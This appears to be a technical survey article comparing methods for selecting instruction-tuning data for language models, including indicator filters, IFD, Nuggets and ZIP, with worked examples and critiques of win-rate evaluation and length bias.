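# Choosing instruction-tuning data for language models: how four kinds of selector compare on model dependence, scalability, adaptability and interpretability

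## What does a data selector do, and on what grounds are selectors compared?

A large language model (LLM) generates text by predicting what comes next. After pretraining on raw text, it continues whatever it receives, so it may respond to a question with a list of further questions. Developers correct this with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model further on pairs of an instruction and a good response. A data selector is a procedure for deciding which pairs are worth training on. It chooses from a candidate pool, the full collection of pairs, and keeps as many as the selection budget allows. The model trained on the chosen pairs is called the target model.

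Alpaca is a widely used pool of 52,002 examples whose responses came from an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. In Hugging Face's *alpaca cleaned*, a tidied copy, one instruction reads "What are the three primary colors?" After explaining mixing, the response turns to coloured light, having begun "The three primary colors are red, blue, and yellow." The pair is fluent and on topic, which favours training on it. But a pretrained model can probably answer the question already, and the pool may hold a dozen similar pairs. Nobody can weigh these points by hand for all 52,002 examples, so a selector has to give each one a score.

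### What training does with one example

Most selectors borrow their numbers from the training process itself. As Qin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami*, set it out, an example has an instruction, sometimes an extra input, and a response. Software wraps these in a template that marks who is speaking and cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the actual response. With x for the instruction and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the response, it is

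> loss = −[ log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + log P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + … ]

The sum covers only the response tokens, with the instruction serving as context. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token, so it gives the same information on another scale. If a model gives the two tokens of a response probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, the average loss is about 1.04 and the perplexity is about 2.8, roughly as if the model were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time.

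Computing a loss takes one forward pass, a single run of the text through the model. Training also needs a backward pass, which works through the same computation in reverse to produce the gradient. The gradient has one number per trainable weight, giving how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and each training step moves the weights a little way against it. A selector that uses losses needs only forward passes, while one that uses gradients needs both passes and must store or compress very long lists of numbers. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) shortens these lists by freezing the original weights and training two thin matrices beside each large one. At rank 8, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has nearly 17 million weights, needs only about 65,000 trainable ones.

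An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces to represent a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, which multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Selectors use cosine similarity to find near-copies or examples close to a query set, which is a few dozen to a few hundred examples of the target task.

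### The problem nobody can solve exactly

Write X for the pool, m for the budget, A(S) for the target model after training on a subset S, and Q for whatever measure of quality one has settled on. The task is to find

> the S ⊆ X with |S| = m for which Q(A(S)) is largest.

Which subset is best depends on how Q is defined. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an openly documented family of models, reports results from training on a base mix of 100,000 examples and then on that mix plus one further source at a time. Adding a set of synthetic instruction-following examples raised the score on IFEval, a test of obeying explicit constraints, from 35.7 to 70.4, but lowered a coding score from 35.4 to 25.0. Whether those examples belong in the best subset therefore depends on what the model is for.

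Even with Q fixed, trying every subset is infeasible. *DsDM* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024) states the same problem for pretraining data and points out that solving it directly would mean training and evaluating a model for every subset of the right size. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 examples from 100, and the number of ways to choose 9,000 from Alpaca has more than ten thousand digits.

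So selectors solve an easier problem. Qin and colleagues describe a common pattern in which a scoring function scores each example and a sampling rule uses the scores to choose a subset. The simplest rule takes the highest-scoring examples until the budget runs out. Another draws examples at random, giving those with higher scores better odds. Taking the top scores ignores the fact that an example's value depends on what else is in the subset. Two near-copies of the primary-colours pair would both score well, but the second would add almost nothing. Many selectors therefore also consider coverage, meaning how closely the subset matches the spread of topics and kinds of example in the whole pool.

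*Towards Faithful Data Selection* (Inane, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) proves that for certain classification problems a good small subset exists, but even with unlimited computing no selector can reliably find it without a validation set far larger than the training set. Query sets of a few hundred examples are far smaller than that. However, the theorem describes a worst case, using problems constructed to have as many rare subpopulations as training examples. The constant in its bound is also so small that the error it proves unavoidable is never more than about 0.002 percentage points. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but whether selectors work on ordinary instruction data has to be tested by experiment.

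### From a thousand examples to millions

Much of the interest in small subsets goes back to a set chosen by hand. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. They took 400 from the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a story-writing forum on Reddit and 50 from an existing collection of tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. Crowd workers compared responses to 300 test prompts and judged LIMA's as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer LIMA's responses to those of the same base model trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples. To explain these results, the paper proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model gets nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people.

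The Alpaca comparison is weaker evidence about selection than its fame suggests, because the two training sets also differed in their writers and sources. Zhou and colleagues' smaller experiments test selection more directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples, once with their quality and style filters and once without, and the model trained on filtered data scored half a point higher on a six-point scale. Enlarging the filtered set up to sixteenfold brought no further gain. ChatGPT graded the responses for helpfulness, which is a poor measure of ability in mathematics or code. In 6 of 10 live conversations, LIMA also failed to follow the prompt at some point in the first three exchanges, until the team added 30 dialogues to the training set.

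Later open recipes used much more data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists a fine-tuning mix of 939,104 prompts. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in *Olmo 3* was fine-tuned on about 2.27 million examples. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) gives about 3.16 million for a model of only 0.3 billion parameters, meant to run on devices. The gap with LIMA is wider when measured in tokens. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion tokens for the post-training of the Olmo 3 family, about 60,000 times LIMA's total, although that figure includes training stages after fine-tuning.

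Builders of these large mixes still select data, but mostly by rule and by source. The Olmo 3 team discarded examples with unclear licences, unfinished reasoning or heavy repetition, cut back irrelevant topics, and then tested whole sources against the base mix. They found each source useful on at least one evaluation and kept some data from each. The open question is now whether scoring examples one by one improves a pool of millions, rather than whether 1,000 examples can be enough.

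### Four kinds of selector

*A Survey on Data Selection for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*; preprint Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews the automatic methods that followed LIMA. It defines the problem as finding the best selection method, which is the one whose size-m subset of the pool scores highest on Q. It sorts methods into four kinds by their scoring rule and the model behind it.

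Indicator filters score each example by defined measures, such as length or word overlap, combine the measures by a rule, and keep the examples that pass a threshold. InstructMining, for instance, fine-tunes models on many subsets of differing quality, records each model's loss on a test set, and fits a linear equation that predicts this loss from instruction length, perplexity, a reward score and a few other measures. Scoring a new example then requires only measuring it and applying the equation.

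Trained selectors train or adapt a large model, often the target model, and score data using its losses, gradients or internal states. One such method, instruction-following difficulty (IFD), first tunes the model briefly on a small, varied subset. It then compares how well the model predicts each response with and without the instruction. If the instruction hardly helps, the method treats the instruction-response pair as difficult and selects it for training.

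Black-box LLM scorers send each example to a strong commercial model through an API and prompt it for a grade or a label. The operator can see the model's reply but not its internals. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of every Alpaca response from 0 to 5 and kept those rated 4.5 or above, which left 9,229 of 52,002. *InsTag* uses ChatGPT to label each example by topic and intent, and favours examples with many labels or new ones.

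Small-model selectors take their scores or embeddings from a model much smaller than the target. They typically use the small model for only part of the selection, as MoDS does. In MoDS, a reward model, trained to predict which responses people prefer, screens the pool for quality. A greedy procedure then picks seed examples by repeatedly adding whichever one lies farthest from those already chosen. The target model trains on these seeds, and the selector then adds the instructions that the model still answers badly.

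These categories overlap. MoDS, for example, fine-tunes the large model as part of selection. Qin and colleagues instead group the same literature by whether a method measures quality, diversity or importance. Grouping by model is more practical for someone paying for the selection, because the model accounts for most of the cost. Newer systems fit neither scheme well. DataMaster, the subject of *Agentic Instruction Data Selection* (2026), is an LLM agent that takes a plain-language request, inspects the pool and sets up a suitable selection strategy. In single-domain experiments, training on its subsets of 10,000 examples beat training on the full pool in 12 of 18 settings, and the calls to hosted models cost under $5 per task on average.

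### The survey's ratings

The JAIR survey rates the four kinds on five dimensions. The table gives each rating with the reason for it.

| Dimension | Indicator filters | Trained selectors | Black-box LLM scorers | Small-model selectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model dependence | Model-agnostic: features come straight from the data | Requires supervised training of a selector, often a large one | Depends on an outside, proprietary API such as GPT-4 | Uses small pretrained models such as BERT |
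| Scalability | High: fast, easy to run in parallel, no model inference | Low: training and inference are expensive | Low: API delays, usage limits and fees | Moderate: slower than simple rules, workable on larger pools |
| Domain adaptability | Low: hand-made features transfer poorly | High: fine-tuning on domain data realigns the selector | Medium: adapts through the prompt, with few or no examples | Low to medium: depends on the pretraining text and any further tuning |
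| Interpretability | High: criteria that anyone can read, such as length | Low: opaque | Low: opaque | Moderate: outputs and saliency analysis give some insight |
| Selection effectiveness | Variable: depends on the measures and the task | High: optimises for usefulness directly | High: a strong model judges usefulness | Medium: better than pure rules, short of large models |

These ratings are the authors' judgements, each argued in a sentence or two. None rests on measured compute, a transfer experiment or a test of whether people understood why the selector chose its data. Some of the arguments look weak. InstructMining, for example, uses perplexity and a reward score, which both come from a model, so the descriptions "model-agnostic" and "no model inference" fit it poorly. The authors name no overall winner but suggest hybrids, in which indicators that need little compute thin the pool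 and a large model examines what is left. *Take the essence and discard the dross* (2024), a review that tried to quantify a dozen methods, points to a similar trade-off, in which the more targeted designs tended to get more out of the data but were often less feasible to use.

Effectiveness is best treated as the standard for judging the other four dimensions. Each of those dimensions raises two questions that an experiment could answer, and the answers can differ.

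Model dependence covers which model a selector must run or train, and whether the data it selects also suits a different target model. A selector that needs GPT-4 might still produce a subset that helps any model, while one that needs only the target model's losses might produce a subset that is useless for other models.

Scalability covers the resources needed to score each example and how the benefit of selection changes as the pool grows. The survey judges scalability only by the first, but a selector that needs few resources is still not worth using if it fails to beat random choice, as many selectors do on large pools.

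Adaptability can be measured by how many new examples or labels a selector needs for a new task, domain or language, and separately by how much new training it needs. Trained selectors are rated "high" because they can be tuned on domain data, but this helps only those who have such data and the resources to tune on it.

Interpretability covers both whether a person can read why an example was chosen and whether that reason predicts the example's effect on the trained model. Engstrom and colleagues found that selectors of pretraining data can meet one criterion without the other. Resemblance to the target task is a readable reason for choosing text, but selecting on it did not consistently beat random choice. Their own method, which estimates each example's effect on the trained model, often picked text that looked like nonsense, yet it produced better models.

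### Random subsets and win rates

A selector has to beat a random subset of the same size, and by enough to justify the resources it uses. Comparison with the full pool is also informative, but it doesn't isolate the effect of which examples were chosen, since a smaller set also changes the length of training. Chen and colleagues ran both comparisons. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 36.93 with 9,000 random Alpaca examples, 38.78 with the 9,000 that ChatGPT rated highest, and 40.86 with all 52,000. On HumanEval, a coding test, the selected set scored 12.20 and the random one 11.59, a difference of one problem out of 164.

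*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) found that budgets vary widely between studies and that many papers omit the zero-shot baseline, the model's score before any tuning.

For open-ended instructions, which have no answer key, researchers usually ask a judge model such as GPT-4 to compare two responses, one from the model trained on the subset and one from its rival. The judge rates each from 1 to 10. Because judges tend to favour a particular position, researchers submit every pair twice with the order reversed, a procedure that *RICo* (2025) and other later selection papers share. Two wins, or a win and a tie, count as a win. A win and a loss cancel out to a tie, as do two ties, and anything else is a loss. The JAIR survey then computes

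> win rate = (wins − losses) / all cases + 1

A value of 1 means parity, 2 means the subset's model won every case, and 0 means it lost every case. Chen and colleagues also had human evaluators compare the model trained on selected data with the model trained on all of Alpaca. Over 160 prompts, the selected-data model had 63 wins, 64 ties and 33 losses, so the formula gives (63 − 33)/160 + 1, or about 1.19. Thirty wins, 130 ties and no losses would give the same figure, so it is worth checking the counts behind a win rate.

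The 95% margin of sampling error for that tally of 160 is about 0.12 either way. The five prompt sets in common use hold 1,030 prompts between them, and a similar mix of verdicts across all of them would still leave a margin of nearly 0.05, before counting any variation between training runs. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers 78% of the time, while crowd workers agreed with each other 82% of the time. GPT-4 is therefore a reasonable judge of which response people like, but the win rate doesn't measure knowledge. GPT-4 preferred the AlpaGasus model to the full-data model, even though the AlpaGasus model scored lower on MMLU.

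Given those margins, the win rates that the JAIR survey takes from the original papers give little support to its effectiveness ratings. With Llama 2 as the base model and Alpaca as the pool, MoDS, a kind of selector rated "medium", reached a win rate of 1.48 with 2,000 examples, while IFD, a kind rated "high", reached 1.43 with about 2,600. With the older Llama and the same number of examples, IFD reached only 1.04, so changing the base model changed the win rate about eight times as much as changing the selector.

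## How do indicator filters work, and are they really independent of models?

In the JAIR survey, Zhang and colleagues call indicator filters model-agnostic and say that they need no model inference (running a trained model on the text). This is true of some indicators, but others are the output of a model.

### Indicators that need only the text

Response length is the simplest indicator, since it requires only counting and sorting. Measures of lexical diversity, such as how soon a text starts reusing its vocabulary, are also based on counting.

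BM25 is a search-engine formula that scores the word overlap between two texts. A shared word counts for more if few texts in the pool contain it, and each repetition adds less than the one before. The formula also lowers the scores of long texts because they contain more words to match. Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, score each candidate by its average BM25 against the query set. If the query set is about tax, sharing the word "deductible" raises a candidate's score far more than sharing "the". The scoring can run on a single processor core, but it misses synonyms, so "doctor" does not match "physician". Other filters similarly compare n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words.

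A compression ratio measures redundancy. File compressors replace repeated strings with short references to earlier copies, so the original size divided by the compressed size is high for repetitive text. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy Law*, built a selector called ZIP that looks for a subset with a low ratio. It works in rounds:

1. Take the remaining examples with the lowest ratios.
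2. Compress each of them together with everything chosen so far, and keep those that give the lowest combined ratio.
3. From these, build a small batch one example at a time, always adding the one that leaves the batch hardest to compress.

The batch joins the subset, and the rounds continue until the budget runs out. A near-copy of an example already chosen should fail at the second step, because the compressor can replace most of it with references. (The common DEFLATE algorithm looks back only 32 kilobytes, so it can miss a copy much further back.)

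Yin and colleagues used ZIP to pick 10,000 examples from a pool of 300,000, then gave each rival selector the same number of tokens. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers to 80 two-turn questions on a 10-point scale, Mistral-7B scored 7.08 with ZIP's subset and 6.85 with a random one. For Llama-3-8B, the scores were 7.28 and 7.16. These are small gains on a short test. Selection took 4.5 hours without a GPU. ZIP needs a clean pool, since random characters are also hard to compress, and the theory behind it assumes that average quality is the same across subsets.

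### Indicators that need a model's output

Computing perplexity requires a forward pass through a language model for every example, and computing a reward score requires one through a reward model. Embedding distances require an embedding model, usually a small one. A filter can apply a threshold to any of these numbers, as it can to length, but a different model would give different numbers for the same text.

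Such scores can also have a hidden length bias. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) warns that reward models give longer responses higher scores regardless of quality. Probability scores can have the opposite bias. In *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026), selectors that favoured text to which the model assigned high probability chose reasoning examples averaging about 9,800 tokens and left out ones averaging about 15,400. The paper attributes this to the length of the individual reasoning steps.

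### InstructMining: learning the weights from training runs

With several indicators, someone has to decide how much each one counts. Cao, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction Mining*, set the weights by experiment:

1. They chose nine candidate indicators: instruction length, response length, lexical diversity, perplexity, distance to neighbours in an embedding space, a reward score, and ratings of naturalness, coherence and understandability from a model called UniEval.
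2. They mixed four sources in random proportions to make 129 subsets of 1,000 examples, and averaged each indicator over each subset.
3. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on every subset and measured each tuned model's loss on 80 test instructions with answers by GPT-4.
4. They fitted a linear equation by least squares, which picks the coefficients that make the squared gaps between predicted and actual log loss add up to as little as possible.
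5. They applied the equation to single examples from new pools and ranked them, with the lowest predicted loss first.
6. They ran an automatic search over subset sizes from 512 to 10,000, which settled on 2,532 examples from a pool of 100,000.

A toy version with three indicators shows the arithmetic. The coefficients and scores here are invented:

> predicted log loss = 0.10 + 0.02 × perplexity − 0.05 × reward − 0.01 × length in hundreds of tokens

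Candidate A is a 60-token answer about primary colours, with perplexity 3 and reward 1.0. Its prediction is 0.10 + 0.06 − 0.05 − 0.006 = 0.104. Candidate B is a 300-token guide to mending a puncture, with perplexity 5 and reward 2.5. Its prediction is 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.125 − 0.03 = 0.045. The filter picks B because its prediction is lower. If another reward model gave B only 1.0, B's prediction would rise to 0.12 and the filter would pick A, although neither text has changed.

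The real equation kept four of the nine indicators:

> log loss ≈ 0.0274 − 0.0078 × reward + 0.4421 × understandability − 0.3212 × naturalness − 0.1520 × coherence

The fitted equation accounts for about 52% of the variation in log loss between subsets. The coefficient for understandability seems to have the wrong sign, because the equation predicts higher loss for more understandable text. Cao and colleagues suspect the cause is translation tasks, which UniEval may rate badly. Another likely cause is that understandability and naturalness are highly correlated across the 129 subsets, which makes it hard to separate their effects with least squares. The move from step 4 to step 5 is also uncertain, because the coefficients describe averages over 1,000 examples and may not hold for single ones.

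Selecting data with the rule lowered the loss it was built to predict. With 1,000 examples from OpenOrca, a pool not used to fit the rule, the loss was 0.958, against 1.001 for a random subset. At 20,000 examples, both losses were 0.991. On four question-answering benchmarks, models trained on 10,000 selected examples averaged 58.65, against 58.74 for models trained on 10,000 random ones. When Cao and colleagues trained with LoRA, the gap in loss shrank to 0.0002. These results are decent evidence that the rule helps when the data budget is small, but weak evidence that it helps more broadly.

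### Dataset Quantization: a rule for diversity

Dataset Quantization (DQ) scores an example only by its position relative to the others, not by its quality. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) designed it for images in *Dataset Quantization* and then tried it on Alpaca. DQ turns each example into an embedding and divides the pool into bins, filling each bin by repeatedly adding the candidate with the highest gain. A candidate's gain is the sum of its squared distances to the examples already in the current bin, minus the sum of its squared distances to those still outside. The gain is therefore high for a candidate that is unlike what the bin holds and close to what remains. When a bin is full, DQ starts another with the remaining examples. Once the whole pool is divided, it draws the same share at random from every bin.

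The bins correct a flaw in the gain function. While a bin holds few examples, the second sum has far more terms than the first and almost entirely determines the gain, so the first bin fills with examples from the crowded middle of the pool. Later bins include examples further from the middle. With too many bins, though, DQ becomes random sampling, and ten bins worked best in the image experiments. *Dataset Condensation with Color Compensation* (2025), also on images, objects that the random draw can discard examples with high gains.

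LLaMA-7B averaged 27.1 over four benchmarks when trained on 20% of Alpaca chosen by DQ, and 27.7 when trained on the full set. With a 2% subset it averaged 26.3, so ten times as much data added less than a point, which suggests that the average responds little to the training data. The loss was larger on MMLU, which tests knowledge, where the model scored 36.6 with 2% of the data, 39.8 with 20% and 41.6 with all of it. The language experiment had no random baseline, so it cannot show whether DQ's choice of examples mattered.

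### Which indicators earn the label

| Indicator or filter | What has to run | Model-agnostic? |
|---|---|---|
| Length, lexical diversity | A counter | Yes |
| BM25 or n-gram overlap | A word index, plus a query set | Yes |
| Compression ratio, ZIP | A file compressor | Yes |
| Embedding distance, DQ | An embedding model | No |
| Perplexity | A language model | No |
| Reward score | A reward model | No |
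| InstructMining | A reward model and UniEval, after 129 fine-tuning runs to set the weights | No |

Both text-based filters that Zhang and colleagues describe under this heading rely on models. On Alpaca, DQ used embeddings from OpenAI's commercial API, a kind of dependence that the survey counts against black-box scorers. All four indicators in InstructMining's final equation come from models, and the plain counts were dropped from it. Scoring 100,000 examples took 150 minutes on eight GPUs, while training on the best 1,000 took 15. The equation also depends heavily on its reward model. When Cao and colleagues removed the reward score and refitted the equation with the remaining indicators, the selected data gave a loss of 0.762 on MT-Bench questions, worse than the 0.746 of random data.

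The survey is inconsistent about whether indicator filters depend on models. Its definition allows measures that use deep learning models, and it names perplexity as an example of a transparent criterion. "No model inference" accurately describes length, BM25 and ZIP, but not the whole category. Even for those three, it means only that the scoring needs no model, and the chosen data may not suit every target model.

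### Length as a filter, and as a bias in the judge

In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) argued for a simple filter based on response length. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses and compared it with models trained on all of Alpaca, on the 1,000 examples that ChatGPT rated highest, and on the hand-picked LIMA set. GPT-4 judged the models' answers to 1,030 prompts, and the longest-response model beat all three. Against LIMA it won 46.3% of comparisons and lost 28.3%, which gives 1.18 on the survey's win-rate formula. ChatGPT had rated most of the long examples only 3.5 out of 5, so the AlpaGasus threshold of 4.5 would have excluded them. The result mostly held for other base models, though LIMA did better with Llama-2-13B.

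Such numbers can arise without any gain in quality, because judge models tend to rate longer answers higher and a model trained on long responses writes long answers. If two models are equally good and the judge picks the longer answer 60% of the time, the one with longer answers wins 60% and loses 40%, a win rate of 1.2.

Zhao and colleagues tested for this bias. In one check, they prevented the rival models from ending an answer before the 150th token, and the judges still preferred the longest-response model. This proves little, since a model forced to write past its natural stopping point may just add padding. In a better check, they prompted a Mistral model trained on all of Alpaca to write longer answers. Its answers averaged 197 tokens, against 184 for the longest-response model, but the longest-response model still won. Human evaluators, told to ignore length, also preferred it to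 the full-Alpaca model in 71% of 425 comparisons. Some of the gain over full Alpaca is therefore probably real.

The win over LIMA is less secure. Zhao and colleagues argue that length can't explain it because the two models' answers were similarly long. But on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4's, the model trained on the longest responses wrote about a third more than the LIMA model. Their win rates were only 3.16% and 2.74%, respectively.

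AlpacaEval has a length-controlled win rate, which uses a logistic regression to separate the effects of length and quality on the verdicts, then predicts what the win rate would be if both responses were the same length (*SP^2DPO*, 2026). *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) uses this version because it tracks Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes, most closely. Not all selection papers have adopted it. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports both raw and length-controlled win rates, whereas *TACOS* (2025) compares its selector with the length filter on raw win rates.

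Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest corrected test of the length filter in *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*. They trained Llama-2-13B on 5,000 examples chosen by several methods from a WizardLM pool. One rival, Repr Filter, skips any example whose embedding is too close to that of one already chosen.

| Selector | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
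|---|---|---|
| Longest responses | 5.86 | 7.04 |
| Repr Filter | 4.91 | 9.55 |
| InsTag | 3.42 | 6.08 |

The length filter leads on the raw rate but falls behind Repr Filter after the correction. Its raw lead is uncertain, because with 805 prompts each raw figure has a standard error of about 0.8 points. IFEval uses a program instead of a judge to check whether each answer follows its instructions. On this test, choosing the longest responses gave the lowest strict score of any selector for both Alpaca and WizardLM, at both 3,000 and 5,000 examples. With 5,000 Alpaca examples, the length filter scored 21.99 and Repr Filter scored 27.17. Yang and colleagues did not include a random subset, so the length filter may still beat random selection.

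Indirect evidence on that point is mixed. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) found that the longest 10% of preference pairs, a different kind of training data, beat a random 10%. But 1,000 long examples also contain more tokens than 1,000 random ones, so a model trained on them gets more training. When Yin and colleagues held the number of tokens equal, the two selectors that picked mostly long examples scored below random selection on both base models, although neither selects for length directly.

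Cao and colleagues found that longer responses were associated with higher loss. However, they measured how well a model fit GPT-4's answers, not whether a judge preferred its output. The average response length in their mixtures also partly reflected which source had supplied most of the examples.

Training settings also affect which dataset appears better. In *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, Moon, Seo and Lim (2025) compared LIMA with the 1,000 longest Alpaca responses under 16 combinations of learning rate, schedule, batch size and number of passes through the data. At least five combinations favoured the long responses on all three test sets, and at least two favoured LIMA. Models trained for 15 passes did much better than those trained for three, the usual number in such studies. With the best settings tested, the long responses arguably still won, but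 GPT-4o's verdicts were not corrected for length.

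## How do trained selectors use a large model's own losses and gradients?

Length and compression ratio give an example the same score for every model, even though the example may teach one model something that another already does well. Trained selectors, the second kind in the JAIR survey, account for this difference. Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) compares a model's losses, Nuggets tries each example as a prompt, and LESS compares gradients.

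### IFD: how much does the instruction help?

A high loss on a response can have two causes. The model may be bad at following the instruction, or the response may be hard to predict in any context, perhaps because it is full of rare names. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, designed IFD to separate the two. It works in five steps:

1. Represent each instruction by an embedding, the average of the base model's final internal states, and use k-means clustering to sort the pool into 100 groups of similar instructions.
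2. Take 10 examples from each group and train the base model on these 1,000 for a single pass, so that it learns the basics of following instructions.
3. Run the trained model on each response in the pool twice, once after its instruction and once alone.
4. Divide the first average loss by the second.
5. Discard ratios above 1 and keep the highest of the rest.

> IFD = (average loss of the response, given the instruction) / (average loss of the response alone)

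Take two invented examples whose responses both have an average loss of 1.6 on their own. The first asks for a sentence in the past tense. Seeing the instruction cuts the loss to 1.2, so the ratio is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. The second asks why leaves change colour, and the instruction cuts the loss only to 1.5, which gives 1.5/1.6 ≈ 0.94. IFD prefers the second. The model already makes good use of the first instruction, so training on it should add little, whereas the second instruction leaves the response almost as hard to predict as before. (The JAIR survey has this the wrong way round, and takes a high score to mean that the instruction strongly influences the output.)

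A ratio above 1 means that the response is harder to predict with its instruction than without it. Extra context should normally help, so Li and colleagues treat such pairs as mismatched. *Quality over Quantity* (2026), which selects training data for chip-design code, still uses this cut-off as its quality filter because the cut-off needs no tuning. However, the rule discards a pair at 1.01 and ranks a pair at 0.99 near the top, although the two may hardly differ.

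*CodeACT* (2024) divides perplexities instead of losses, which can change the ranking. Perplexity is the exponential of loss, so the perplexity ratio depends only on the difference between the two losses. A response whose loss falls from 1.6 to 1.5 gets e^1.5/e^1.6 = e^−0.1, or about 0.90. A response whose loss falls from 0.4 to 0.3 gets the same score, although the two loss ratios are about 0.94 and 0.75.

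Li and colleagues selected about 5% of Alpaca, some 2,600 examples, and trained LLaMA-7B on them. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting model beat the official Alpaca model, which was trained on the full dataset. Three people also compared the two models on 100 instructions, and by majority vote the selected-data model had 49 wins, 25 ties and 26 losses, or 1.23 on the survey's win-rate formula. Models trained on random subsets of 5%, 10% and 15% all lost to full Alpaca with ChatGPT as the judge, so the choice of examples seems to have mattered. Subsets with the highest plain loss also did much worse than full Alpaca, which supports dividing by the loss of the response alone.

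The benchmark results are less favorable. The average over four tests rose from 50.21 to 52.06, but only because the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, rose from 42.65 to 53.92. The MMLU score fell from 41.73 to 36.51. In human comparisons, a model trained on 10% of WizardLM, a pool of more complex instructions, was roughly even with one trained on the full pool, with 37 wins, 32 ties and 31 losses.

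The initial training helps but isn't essential. Without it, a model trained on the top 10% of Alpaca still beat one trained on the full set. Initial training on 300 examples brought a clear gain, and using more examples brought no further gain. For Llama 2, Li and colleagues skipped this stage and scored the pool with the base model, wrapping each example in a chat prompt.

It is less clear that IFD measures difficulty. Among the 5% of Alpaca examples with the highest scores, the most common requests are to write or generate a story. Among the lowest 5%, the most common are to rewrite or edit a sentence. Li and colleagues conclude that IFD finds instructions that call for creativity and deep understanding. A plainer explanation is that a request to edit a sentence already contains most of the response, while a request for a story specifies very little of it. The ratio would then be high for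 stories even if the model wrote them well. IFD probably also favours long responses, because the first few sentences reveal the topic and the instruction then adds less information. *T-SHIRT* (2025) builds on IFD and nonetheless treats it as an established measure of quality.

### Nuggets: does the example work as a prompt?

Models can learn a task from a worked example in the prompt, with no change to their weights. This is in-context learning, or one-shot learning when there is a single example. *One-Shot Learning as Instruction Data Prospector for Large Language Models* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) introduces Nuggets, a selector that uses one-shot learning to favour examples that help the model with many other tasks.

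Nuggets needs a set of anchor tasks with known answers. Li and colleagues drew 1,000 at random from Alpaca. For each anchor, the model first gets the task alone, and Nuggets records the average log-probability per word that the model gives the correct answer. This is the zero-shot score. Nuggets then puts a candidate's instruction and response in front of the task and measures the same answer again, which gives the one-shot score. The model never has to write anything. The candidate's golden score is the share of anchors on which it helped:

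> golden score of z = (number of anchors whose one-shot score with z exceeds their zero-shot score) / (number of anchors)

A candidate that raises the score on 830 of 1,000 anchors gets 0.83. The formula counts how many anchors improve, not by how much, so a candidate that helps slightly on 600 anchors and hurts badly on 400 still gets 0.6.

The direct way to measure an example's value would be to fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each one. For Alpaca this would take 52,002 copies, and one example gives an unstable update anyway. Li and colleagues argue that a prompt can stand in for the update. Their argument concerns attention, the operation by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. Write X_z for the candidate's token vectors, X_t for the anchor task's, W_K and W_V for two of the model's weight matrices, and q for the vector of the token that the model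 is processing. If one leaves out the softmax, the function that turns attention scores into proportions, the output splits in two:

> output ≈ W_V X_t (W_K X_t)ᵀ q + W_V X_z (W_K X_z)ᵀ q

The first term is what the model would compute from the task alone. The second has the same form, so adding the candidate to the prompt looks like adding something to a weight matrix, as training does. But the algebra omits the softmax that the models in these experiments use, and it doesn't show that the added term resembles the update from real training. The argument makes the method plausible, but the evidence for it has to come from the trained models.

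Li and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on subsets of Alpaca and had GPT-4 compare its answers on AlpacaEval with those of text-davinci-003:

| Training data | Examples | Win rate (%) | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 52,002 | 25.43 | 396 |
| Golden score 0.5 or below | 9,542 | 10.96 | 241 |
| Above 0.8 | 7,525 | 32.48 | 519 |
| Above 0.85 | 619 | 28.20 | 617 |

The very poor result for the low-scoring examples is good evidence that the golden score reflects real differences between examples. Length may explain part of the difference in win rates, which aren't corrected for it, since the model trained on examples scoring above 0.8 wrote answers 31% longer than the full-data model's. Length can't explain all of it, because training on the 619 highest-scoring examples produced even longer answers but a lower win rate. The comparison also lacks a random subset of 7,525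 examples.

The choice of anchors also affects the results. When Li and colleagues replaced the 1,000 random anchors with 100 from the centres of k-means clusters, only 5,419 examples scored above 0.8, and they gave a win rate of 34.25%. The threshold doesn't carry over between models. On the same pool, 10,409 examples score above 0.8 for Llama-2-7B and 36,068 for Mistral-7B, so a user would have to find a new threshold for each model.

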